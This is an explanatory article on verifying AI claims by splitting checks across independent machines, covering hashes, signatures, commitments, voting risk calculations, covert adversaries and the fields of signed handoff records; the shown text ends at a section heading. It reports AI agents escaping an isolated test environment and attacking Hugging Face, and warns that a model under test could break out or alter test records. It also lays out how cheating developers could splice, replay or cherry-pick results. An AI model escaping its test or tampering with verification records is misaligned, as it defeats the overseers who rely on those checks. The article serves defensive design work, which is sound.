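# Splitting AI verification across independent machines with cryptographic handoffs

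## What is being verified, and why one machine is not enough

AI verification means checking claims about which AI model ran, what data went into it, what came out, and how it scored on a test. A company may make such claims to a regulator or a customer, and a government may make them to another government under a treaty. The recipient usually cannot watch the computers at work, and is often not allowed to inspect the model because its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) are a trade or state secret. One response is to split the checking across several independent machines. Each machine does one step and passes on its result with cryptographic evidence that the next machine can test, so no single machine has to be trusted by everyone. These designs have no settled name, and their parts come from confidential computing (hardware that shields a program from the computer's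 owner), software supply-chain security, outsourced computation and arms control.

A developer might claim that a model, M, wrote a certain set of answers and passed a safety test, T, with them. The simplest way to support this claim is to have a single computer run M on the questions, log the run, mark the answers and print "passed". But whoever controls that computer can run a more cautious model instead of M, edit the log, change the marks or skip the test, and the printout will look the same.

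The obvious suspect is the operator, which here is the developer itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat false declarations as a basic problem for any verification scheme and point out that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to neglect risks that fall on others. An outside intruder might also have taken over the machine, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on today's confidential computing if a state such as the United States or China tried hard to break it.

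The AI system under test may interfere with the test. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A system that can act outside its test environment might also be able to alter the record of the test, especially if the record is stored on the machine where the system runs.

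Four machines can divide the work instead. Machine A logs what goes into M and what comes out. Machine B reruns M on the logged questions and compares its answers with the logged ones. Machine C grades the answers against T, and machine D releases the verdict, pass or fail. If the developer secretly ran a more cautious model than the declared M, B's answers will differ from those in the log. The developer would have to tamper with A to edit the log, and with C or D to change the grade. How much harder this makes cheating depends on how independent the machines are. The division also limits the information each machine needs. B needs the weights and the questions, C does not need the weights, and D needs only the grade.

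### Prover, Verifier and the tools between them

The Prover is the party whose AI work is under examination, and the Verifier is the party that wants assurance about it. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. Their Prover may be a private institution or a government, and their Verifier may be a government body or a third party. Despite the name, a Prover may be trying to prove something false. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state may have to play both roles under a treaty, demonstrating its own compliance while checking that of its peers. In the example, the developer is the Prover, and the Verifier could be a national AI safety institute.

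A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a string of fixed length, and finding other data with the same string is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, they begin 185f8db3. Two machines can therefore check whether they hold the same copy of M by comparing 64 characters, however large the weights are. But if the developer changes one weight even slightly, the hash changes completely, so comparing hashes can identify only exact copies. Harack and colleagues consider it a very different problem to devise a fingerprint that shows two models are nearly identical even when someone is trying to make them look unrelated.

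A **digital signature** ties data to the holder of a key. Each signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can share. Machine A signs the hash of its log with its private key, and machine B checks the signature with A's public key. The check fails if even one character of the log was changed on the way. A valid signature shows that a holder of A's key signed this log, but not that the log is true. A developer who has copied the key can sign an invented log. This is one reason to keep keys inside hardware and have the hardware sign a statement of which software the machine loaded (attestation).

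A **commitment** is a published value that fixes data so that the owner can reveal it later but cannot change it. Suppose the developer sends the Verifier a hash of M's answers on Monday and the answers on Friday. The Verifier hashes the answers and compares the result with Monday's hash. If the developer changed an answer in between, the two hashes differ.

A plain hash hides long texts but hides short ones badly. If the committed data are a single multiple-choice letter, the Verifier can hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing and reveal both together. For very high stakes, Harack and colleagues suggest making commitments with several hash algorithms in parallel and requiring the revealed data to match all of them. They would use only modern, well-designed algorithms, because some older ones could in theory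 let the Verifier learn something about the hidden data.

A **challenge** is the Verifier's demand to see the data behind a commitment of its choosing. Suppose the developer has committed separately to 10,000 answers, and the Verifier picks 50 at random for the developer to produce. The other 9,950 stay private, but the developer had reason to prepare all 10,000 honestly because it could not know which ones the Verifier would pick. The developer must commit before learning the Verifier's selection, since otherwise it could prepare 50 honest answers and invent the rest.

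### The four stages

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes a pipeline that combines these tools. It considers an AI data centre under a possible international agreement, whose operator must show that it ran no undeclared work.

The pipeline begins with the Prover's own work, for instance a cluster of AI chips that answers customers' requests. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, then capture evidence by hashing the data that enter and leave. The Verifier receives the hashes. The Prover keeps the data and must do so for as long as the agreement requires, because a challenge may come at any time.

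Re-execution comes next, when the Verifier issues a challenge. The Prover's data and the hashes go to a separate secure cluster that the Verifier trusts but whose contents it cannot read. The cluster reruns the computation on the recorded inputs, and the outputs should match the recorded ones. In the last stage, the compliance check, the cluster evaluates the computations against the rules.

Each stage settles a question that the previous stage left open. A hash fixes which answers left the building but doesn't show that M produced them. Re-execution shows that M produced them, but not whether they are acceptable. The compliance check tests whether they are acceptable, which is useful only if M actually produced them.

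Cankaya and colleagues design only the capture stage. They leave re-execution and the compliance check to other work, and they assume that physical monitoring would keep hidden transmitters out of the buildings. How the parts of the pipeline will fit together is therefore still an assumption.

In the example, the developer's cluster does the Prover's work, machine A captures, machine B re-executes and machine C checks compliance. Machine D has no counterpart among the four stages, but it helps address a worry that Baker and colleagues discuss. A Prover that cannot see the test questions may fear that the test is a disguised way of copying its model. Their first answer is to release very little information, for instance only "pass" or "fail". That verdict carries one bit, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. A separate machine that only releases the verdict is easier to inspect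 than one that also holds the answers and runs the grading program.

Other proposals divide the work into fewer parts. In the scheme of Harack and colleagues, the Prover's data centre produces commitments, and a neutral data centre, which both sides build, maintain and secure together, takes in the Prover's data and the Verifier's secret tests and returns results. Re-execution and grading could then both happen in the neutral data centre, which would remove a handoff but require more trust in that one facility.

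### Accurate, compliant, and nothing left out

A Prover can break a rule in more than one way, and the checks that catch one kind of violation may miss another, so Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals. They focus on large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

Their subgoal 1.A is to verify that declared work is accurate, meaning that the Prover did the training or ran the model it reported. In the example, this means verifying that M, and no other model, wrote the answers.

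Subgoal 1.B is to verify that the declared work is compliant. In the example, this means verifying the claim that the answers pass T. An accurate declaration can still describe a violation. The paper's cases include an operator that openly declares a deployment that lacked a required approval and hopes nobody notices, and an honest declaration of training data that contain prohibited biological sequences.

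Subgoal 2 is to verify that nothing is undeclared. The Verifier looks for unreported work on computers it knows about (2.A) and for clusters that nobody has reported (2.B).

Machines B and C serve the first two subgoals. Machine A can help with 2.A if it sees all the traffic, not just what the developer chooses to show it. None of the four machines can find a hidden data centre. For that, Baker and colleagues turn to means such as chip inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence. The gap matters because, they argue, a rational cheat targets the subgoal where detection is least likely, so a scheme is only about as good at detecting violations as it is on its weakest subgoal. They caution, though, that a cheat might also spread small violations over several subgoals.

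Baker and colleagues allow that a Verifier with a narrower question, such as whether a certain computation took place, can skip or simplify some subgoals. But omissions can make even an apparently narrow claim like "M passed T" misleading. If M's answers vary between runs, the developer can run the test thirty times, report the one run in which M passed, and have B and C correctly confirm it, so the Verifier would also need to know about the other twenty-nine runs.

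### Goals that can fail separately

A split design has to meet several goals, and success at one is no evidence of success at the others.

The simplest requirement is a **correct verdict**: "pass" if M passed and "fail" if it failed. This matters to the Prover too, because a hostile or careless Verifier could fail a model that should have passed.

**Secrecy** covers both the model and the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists the weights first among the things a model owner may want to keep private. Harack gives two reasons to protect the test questions. Some are dangerous in themselves, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge. And a developer that has seen the questions can prepare the model to pass them, which defeats their purpose. This can happen without bad intent.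 Google DeepMind (2026) describes "benchmark contamination", where a model has already seen the test questions and its results deserve only limited trust. Without technical help, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains, either the company has to send out its model or the evaluator has to hand over its test.

Protecting the Prover's secrets also makes it harder to reach a correct verdict. Baker and colleagues consider showing the Prover more of the tests to ease its fear of theft, but note that this would make the tests easier to cheat. Their alternative is a program, approved in advance by both sides, that limits what a test may do. For example, it could let a test run the model but not read individual weights.

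**Completeness** means that no relevant work is missing from the record. It is the hardest goal to demonstrate, because a missing record leaves nothing to check. Harack and colleagues note that proving a claim like "no X is occurring" often requires an exhaustive search of the ways X could occur. For example, to show that a data centre has only monitored connections, the Prover would have to convince the Verifier that no other device in the building can send a signal out.

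**Availability** means that the checks run when people need them and do not hold up the work under examination. Cankaya and colleagues require their capture device to handle millions of packets a second with as little delay as possible. Splitting verification across machines makes availability worse. If each of four machines works 99 per cent of the time, they fail independently, and the verdict needs all four, the chain works about 96 per cent of the time. A scheme also needs a rule for whether the developer's cluster stops or runs unwatched when the chain is down. A Prover that can cause breakdowns would prefer the cluster to run unwatched.

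### Proposals and pilots

The field has proposals and pilots but no agreed standard, and the pilots so far have mostly addressed secrecy. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI safety institute and OpenMined piloted an evaluation in secure enclaves, which are areas of a chip that keep data encrypted in memory. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, describes it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a small-scale test that used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake.

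In a pilot announced in August 2026, the evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, with unreleased questions. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), specifies an NVIDIA H100 enclave on Google's cloud and a selection of private questions from AILuminate, a benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. Its contributors believe the pilot was the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark from each other. The pilot is good evidence that mutual secrecy is workable between willing partners, but much weaker evidence about a Prover that is set on cheating, because the guarantee depends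 on the enclave, which ran in the cloud of the company whose model was being tested.

Evidence for the longer pipeline is thinner. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software, but write that the setup still needs empirical validation. Baker and colleagues call the methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI "nascent", and expect that determined states could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. Harack is more hopeful and thinks the approach of the 2024 pilot could work at scale today. The two views are closer than they sound, because he is referring to commercial models of low to medium sensitivity and does not assume that the same tools would protect state secrets. Harack and colleagues rate rules on what data centres compute as not verifiable if states began today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

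Standards bodies are also at an early stage. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping models, data and benchmarks confidential. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, among other things (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

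## What splitting the work does to the risk of compromise

Dividing a verification among several machines can make a false verdict more likely, because an attacker has more machines to choose from. Splitting the work reduces this risk when the machines check one another and don't share weaknesses.

### Three ways to build one chain

Three of the machines in the example are B, which reruns the model M; C, which grades the answers; and D, which releases the verdict. Suppose an attacker has an illustrative 5 per cent chance of controlling any given machine, and that controlling one doesn't change the chance of controlling another. An attacker who controls a machine can make it output anything.

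If one machine does all three jobs, the risk of a false verdict is 5 per cent.

Now suppose three machines do one job each, and each accepts whatever the previous one sends. An attacker who controls B can feed C invented answers, which C will grade correctly, and an attacker who controls D can ignore B and C altogether. The verdict is safe only if all three machines are, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 per cent, so the risk rises to 14.3 per cent.

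If each job instead goes to two machines that must produce the same result before the chain continues, the attacker needs to control both machines in a pair to pass a false result. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Over three pairs, the risk of a false verdict is 0.75 per cent, less than a sixth of the risk with one machine. But with six machines, the chance that the attacker controls at least one is 26.5 per cent. One compromised machine can halt the process by not matching its partner's result, and it can leak any secret that all six can see.

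If there is also a 2 per cent chance that all six machines share a flaw, for instance in a common operating system, the risk of a false verdict returns to about 2.7 per cent. Adding machines cannot bring the risk below 2 per cent, even if a hundred had to agree, because they would all share the flaw. Engineers call it a **common-cause failure** when one flaw or one attacker defeats several supposedly independent machines at once.

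In general, let p be the chance that an attacker controls a machine and m the number of stages. The risk of a false verdict is then

- 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for an unchecked chain;
- 1 − (1 − pʳ)ᵐ if each stage runs on r machines that must all agree;
- c + (1 − c)P if a chain with risk P also has a chance c of a flaw shared by all its machines.

An unchecked chain can still be safer than a single machine if its machines are simpler and therefore harder to break into. With three stages, each machine's risk of compromise would have to fall below 1.7 per cent to match the single machine's 5 per cent.

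The figure of 0.75 per cent also depends on who compares the results. If one extra machine does all the comparing, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of controlling it, the risk rises to 5.7 per cent, which is higher than without splitting. Each machine in the next pair should therefore compare the results itself, and the Verifier should compare the last two results on its own equipment.

### When k of n machines must agree

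Requiring every machine to agree gives each of them a veto. A softer rule accepts a result once k out of n machines report it. An attacker needs k machines to get a false result accepted, and the chance of controlling at least k is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i machines out of n. To block a true result, the attacker needs n − k + 1 machines, so the same sum applies with n − k + 1 as its starting point. To learn a secret that every machine sees, one machine is enough, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a single stage with p at 5 per cent, the rules compare as follows.

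| Machines that must agree | False result accepted | True result blocked | Shared secret exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 22.6% |

Adding a third machine to a pair and accepting two matching results makes the stage much harder to block but somewhat increases the risk of a false result. No rule in the table improves secrecy, which gets worse with every machine that sees the secret.

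This calculation assumes that every machine is equally likely to be compromised. If the probabilities differ, one must calculate the probability of each combination separately and add them up. When three machines have a 1, 5 and 20 per cent chance of being compromised, a two-of-three vote accepts a false result 1.2 per cent of the time. That is worse than the 1 per cent for the best machine alone, because the two weaker machines can outvote it.

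### Giving each machine few powers

The chance of losing a secret depends on how many machines hold it. If only the two B machines hold the weights, the attacker's chance of reaching them is 9.75 per cent instead of 26.5 per cent, which is still higher than the 5 per cent for a single machine. A designer can add machines to check that the verdict is correct, add spares to keep the process running, and keep the weights on as few machines as possible to protect them. These aims conflict, and the calculation cannot show how much of one to give up for another.

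B should not hold a signing key. It is the most exposed machine because it runs M, which may itself try to break out. If B held the key that signs verdicts, M could sign its own "passed" verdict, and C and D would no longer matter. A small separate device can sign B's output instead. M could still corrupt an answer, which the other B machine would contradict, but it could not take the key and sign other results later.

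### Programs that fail together

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 is valid only if the two machines fail independently. Software engineers relied on a similar assumption when they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults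 from every program.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 inputs with multiple failures.

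A common teacher or campus does not explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. The students made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results at limited precision. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered that the angle at one point can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They limited their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

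Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that UCLA's own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had not tested for independence. Those experiments counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, whose group included one of the critics, John Kelly. It used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached the same conclusion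 as theirs.

In the 1986 experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004. Based on the individual rates, independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.000001, so the actual rate was several dozen times what the simple formula predicts.

Another objection has some merit for verification. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That seems right for a missile defence, but in verification, matching errors give a false verdict, while errors that differ stop the chain. The form of the output therefore matters. If two faulty machines each return M's full answers, they will probably disagree,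 but if they return only "pass" or "fail" and both are wrong, they must agree.

AI coding agents make it easier to produce separate versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with these agents in place of the students. They produced 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced most errors to weaknesses in the specification.

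*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. If the developer and the Verifier use the same AI model to write their checking software, their programs will probably share many of its mistakes.

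All these experiments measured accidental failures. Only two of a million random tests made eight of the 1986 programs fail together, but an attacker who had found such an input could use it every time. The experiments therefore probably understate how useful shared faults are to an attacker looking for them.

### Separate servers under one roof

Machines can also share an owner, an administrator or a supplier. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that promise security as long as an attacker controls no more than a set number of servers. One example is a service that backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key among several servers, so that none of them holds the whole key. Even if a developer rents the servers from different cloud companies, the developer can log in to all of them, so a thief with the developer's password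 can collect every piece.

Dauterman and colleagues used published documents to examine how real organisations had handled this. Some achieved real separation, with much effort. Mozilla gathers usage statistics from Firefox through two servers, one run by Mozilla and the other by the non-profit ISRG, so that neither sees an individual's data. Meta does joint calculations with advertisers in a comparable way, and at first needed months to bring in each new advertiser. In other cases the separation was partly nominal. Several firms that look after cryptocurrency split the signing key among several hardware modules, but one company installs and maintains all the modules and the customer cannot check the set-up. Some shared ledgers rent many of their nodes from the same infrastructure provider, so anyone who broke into that provider could take over a large part of the network.

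Dauterman and colleagues' remedy is to let users audit the separation. Each server runs its program in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which attests to the hash of the code, and keeps an append-only log of past versions. A user compares the hashes and logs from all the servers. Tampering is still possible, but it leaves evidence that the user can publish. The researchers recommend using several types of TEE so that a flaw in one vendor's product does not expose every server. In their prototype, the added protection increased the time for one signing operation from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds.

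The audit has an acknowledged gap. It confirms that all servers run the same code, so a bug or backdoor in that code is on all of them. Closing the gap would require separately written programs or a mathematical proof that the code is correct. If the two B machines run identical software, anyone can compare the hashes, but one bug can defeat both. Using different software makes a shared bug less likely, though the 1986 experiment shows that it is still a real possibility, and the Verifier has to inspect two programs instead of one.

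### One party's trust or both parties'

The 0.25 per cent figure for a pair assumes an outsider who starts with no control of either machine. The risk also depends on who supplies the machines, because a developer that wants a false "pass" already has full control of its own.

A machine is **unilaterally trusted** if only one party trusts it, and **mutually trusted** if both do. Mutual trust is hard to establish between rivals, because each must be confident that the other has hidden nothing in the chips or software. Baker and colleagues still rely on it in several places, such as network taps that both sides have vetted and computing clusters whose security both sides can confirm. The alternative is to pair two unilaterally trusted machines, one supplied by the developer and one by the Verifier, and accept a result only if their outputs match.

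Such a pair does not lower the risk of a false "pass", because the developer has to break into only the Verifier's machine at each stage. At 5 per cent a stage, the risk over three stages is 14.3 per cent, the same as in the unchecked chain. The pair does protect both parties, since neither can falsify a result with its own machine alone and neither has to trust the other's hardware. To lower the risk as well, the Verifier can add a second machine of its own from a different supplier, which brings the risk per stage back to 0.25 per cent if the two fail independently. But then another machine that the developer doesn't control handles its data, and the developer will want to see everything that leaves that machine, for example through optical splitters, which copy the light signals on a cable.

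### Attackers who do not want to be caught

The figures so far are the chances that an attack would work. Whether anyone tries it also depends on the risk of being caught. Cryptographers have usually assumed either that dishonest participants follow a protocol's rules while trying to learn more than they should, or that they break the rules in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced an intermediate type, the **covert adversary**, which is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. Protocols against such an adversary guarantee that honest parties will catch cheating with at least a fixed probability, which Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, call the deterrence factor. They note that these protocols are significantly more efficient than those that must withstand every attack.

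The required probability of detection depends on the stakes. Let G be what the developer gains if nobody notices the cheating, L what it loses if the Verifier catches it, and ε the probability that the Verifier does. The developer loses on average by cheating if εL is greater than (1 − ε)G, which means ε is greater than G/(G + L). So ε must exceed 10 per cent if the loss would be nine times the gain, and 90 per cent if the gain would be nine times the loss.

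A partial break-in is less useful to an attacker that needs to stay hidden. In the design with three pairs, an attacker has a 26.5 per cent chance of holding at least one machine, but it cannot use a single machine to falsify a result without causing a visible mismatch. Repeated attempts also make discovery more likely. An attacker that runs a 5 per cent risk of discovery each time has a 92 per cent chance of being found out at least once in fifty independent attempts.

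Deterrence fails if one success is worth any punishment, as it might be for a state that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model. It also fails if cheaters go unpunished. In the basic version of the theory, an honest party may know that it was cheated but be unable to prove it to a judge. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault. A cheater that can plausibly blame such a fault risks less, but if the Verifier treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will soon end the agreement.

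An attacker can also lower its risk by building a copy of the verification set-up and rehearsing in private until the attack works reliably. The cross-checks that protect the verdict do not deter a thief who only reads the weights from a machine, because reading them causes no mismatch. And a Verifier cannot assume that a fine on the developer will deter an AI model under test.

### The weakest subgoal

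Covert adversaries strengthen the case for Baker and colleagues' rule that a regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration, 90 per cent for a declared violation, 80 per cent for undeclared work in a known data centre and 30 per cent for a hidden data centre. A developer that has all four options will build the hidden data centre, so the regime as a whole has about a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. Better machines for re-execution might raise the chance of catching a false declaration to 99 per cent, but the overall chance would stay at about 30 per cent.

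They propose strengthening a subgoal by using several verification methods for it. They describe six "largely independent" layers: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If two layers each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre and are independent, together they have a 51 per cent chance. But layers can share causes of failure here too. The taps and the sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data, and a small, loyal team of accomplices would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

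Baker and colleagues point out exceptions to this rule. It assumes that no violation is much more expensive than another, but a hidden data centre may cost far more than a false declaration. It also ignores small violations that add up. Suppose a rule applies from 2,000 AI chips upwards. A developer could run 1,200 undeclared chips in a known data centre and 1,200 in a hidden one, staying under the limit at each site despite having 2,400 in total. They propose a safety margin. If the limit for each subgoal were 1,000 chips, both parts would count as violations. Splitting a violation can help the cheat stay under the limits, but it can also harm the cheat by giving the Verifier two chances to find something, unless whatever hides one part also hides the other.

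### Who must collude

The table applies these points to the example. It assumes that every stage runs on two machines, one that the developer trusts and one that the Verifier trusts, and that the two must agree.

| Gain | Who must collude | Why that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A false "pass" | The developer and someone who controls the Verifier's machine at any one stage | The two machines of that stage agree on a false result, and later stages build on it |
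| A false "fail" | The Verifier and someone who controls the developer's machine at any one stage | The same attack in the other direction |
| A copy of M's weights | Nobody but the Verifier, if its B machine has an unwatched way to send data out | B needs the weights to rerun M |
| The test questions | Nobody but the developer, unless its machines are sealed against their own operator | Its B machine runs M on the questions |
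| No verdict at all | Nobody; either party can do it alone | One machine that stops or disagrees halts the chain |
| Hidden work on other computers | The developer and the staff who know about it | The chain checks only what reaches it |
| Any verdict the attacker wants | Nobody but a supplier whose hardware or software is in both machines of a pair | One backdoor controls both results |

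## What a handoff record must contain

A **handoff record** is a signed message that lists the data a machine received, the program it ran and the result it produced. Another machine needs this exact claim to check the work. A valid signature does not stop a cheat from using a genuine record in the wrong place, so each field of the record prevents one form of this misuse.

### One attack for every field

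In the example, machine A logs the questions sent to model M and the answers it returns, and machine B reruns M. Suppose both machines work correctly, but the developer controls the storage and the network between them and can swap, drop or repeat their messages.

All records of one test run need the same run identifier. Suppose the test T has ten sections, each with its own record, and M has an even chance of passing any section. In thirty runs, M has only a 2.9 per cent chance of passing all ten sections in the same run. Without a run identifier, though, the developer can combine records from different runs, such as section one from the fourth run and section two from the seventeenth. After thirty runs, the developer almost certainly has a passing record for every section. This attack, known as splicing, uses genuine records to make it appear that M passed the whole test in one run when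 it never did.

The record must also include the stage's position in the sequence. If M gives the same answers twice, B's record of the rerun contains the same questions and answers as A's log. The developer could then skip the rerun and submit A's record again in place of B's, and a recipient that accepts any approved key would not notice.

A handoff record must contain hashes of the input and output so that nobody can replace the log undetected. If A signed only a note that it had logged run 417, the developer could attach any log to the note. With the hashes in the record, B detects a changed answer when it hashes the log. B's own record also needs the input hash, because otherwise nobody could tell whether B had rerun M on the same questions or on easier ones.

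The record should contain a hash of the grading program and the pass mark, so that the developer can't choose the test after seeing the answers. If M gets 78 of 100 questions right and nobody has fixed the pass mark, the developer can decide that 75 is enough. The record should also contain hashes of M's weights and settings, because a model's name doesn't identify them precisely. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, notes that a provider may change the weights behind a name. In one of his early experiments, the answers from two honest runs of the same question differed almost as much as answers to unrelated questions, because a command-line tool had picked up settings from the machine it ran on.

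A **replay attack** reuses an old message. Suppose M passed in March, the developer has retrained it since, and the Verifier asks for a new test in June. The developer can resend the March records, and all the signatures will be valid. To prevent this, the Verifier issues a new random number, called a nonce, for each run, and A includes it in the record. Nobody could have known June's nonce in March. A date would be weaker evidence, because the developer may control A's clock. The nonce shows only that A signed the record after the Verifier issued the number. Somebody else has to confirm when the record arrived to show that A signed it before a certain time.

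Each record must contain the hash of the previous one so that the Verifier can detect deletion and reordering. If A makes one record an hour, the developer might delete record 14 to hide a bad hour. But record 15 contains the hash of record 14, which doesn't match record 13, and the developer can't repair the chain without A's key. The hashes don't reveal deletions at the end of the chain. If the developer deletes the newest records, 20 to 24, the first 19 still form an intact chain, and the Verifier notices only if it knows there should be 24.

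The record must identify its signer to prevent impersonation. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a record as "machine A", so B needs a list of each machine's keys from a source other than the sender.

### A complete record and B's checks

A's record for run 417 could look like this. The hashes are invented and shortened.

```
format                        handoff record, version 1, SHA-256
run                           0417
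stage                         1 of 4 (capture)
questions (10,000)            7be1...
answers (10,000)              c40a...
declared model                93d2...
declared settings             1f7c...
grading program, pass mark    5ae8...
nonce                         e2b6...
previous record from A        d091...
signer                        machine A, key 2
signature                     88fa...
```

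A can verify only some of these fields. It has access to the questions and answers but not to the weights in the developer's cluster, so the model hash it passes on is the developer's own declaration. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry security specification, makes a similar distinction. It requires recipients to check values that a user supplies, which it treats as untrusted, but not values that the build platform sets, because recipients already trust the platform.

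B goes through the following checks before it starts M, since a model that can break out might interfere with them.

1. B looks up which key may sign for stage 1 and uses it to check the signature, which covers all the other fields. It rejects a record with fields it does not recognise.
2. It compares the run identifier and the nonce with copies that it received directly from the Verifier, and makes sure that it has not processed this nonce before.
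3. It hashes the last record it has from A and compares the result with the "previous record" field.
4. It hashes the questions and answers it has received and compares the results with the record.
5. It hashes the weights and settings it is about to use and compares them with the declared ones.

If a check fails, B stops. Otherwise it reruns M. B's record contains the hash of A's record, the same run identifier and nonce, stage 2, and a hash of the new answers. A separate device signs it, because B should not hold a key. B does not use the pass mark, but it copies the hash so C can confirm that it is grading by the rules in A's record.

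All machines must also turn the fields into bytes in the same way. If a program writes the run and stage numbers one after the other, "run 4, stage 17" and "run 41, stage 7" both become 417 and have the same hash.

### One hash for ten thousand answers

A hashes the log as a **Merkle tree**. It hashes every answer separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The root goes into the record. The developer can then prove one answer without handing over the whole log, which would be necessary if A had hashed the log as a single file.

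A log of eight answers has eight hashes in the level above them, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that answer 3 belongs to the log, the developer shows answer 3, the hash of answer 4, the joint hash of answers 1 and 2, and the joint hash of answers 5 to 8. The Verifier hashes answer 3, combines the result with each of the other hashes in turn, and should get the root in A's record. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 10,000 answers needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. If the Verifier challenges 50 answers, the proofs total about 22 kilobytes.

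The machines have to agree on the details of the tree, such as the block size. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cuts a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and a machine that used another block size would get a different root for the same model. A careful design also marks the hashes of answers differently from joint hashes, so that a cheat cannot present a pair of joined hashes as an answer.

Training data needs a different method because training programs shuffle it. Gan and Ghodsi use lattice hashing, which adds up the fingerprints of the items. The sum does not depend on order, and adding or removing an item takes one addition or subtraction. Where order matters, as in a model's weights, they hash each block together with its position.

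### Why a short prompt needs a salt

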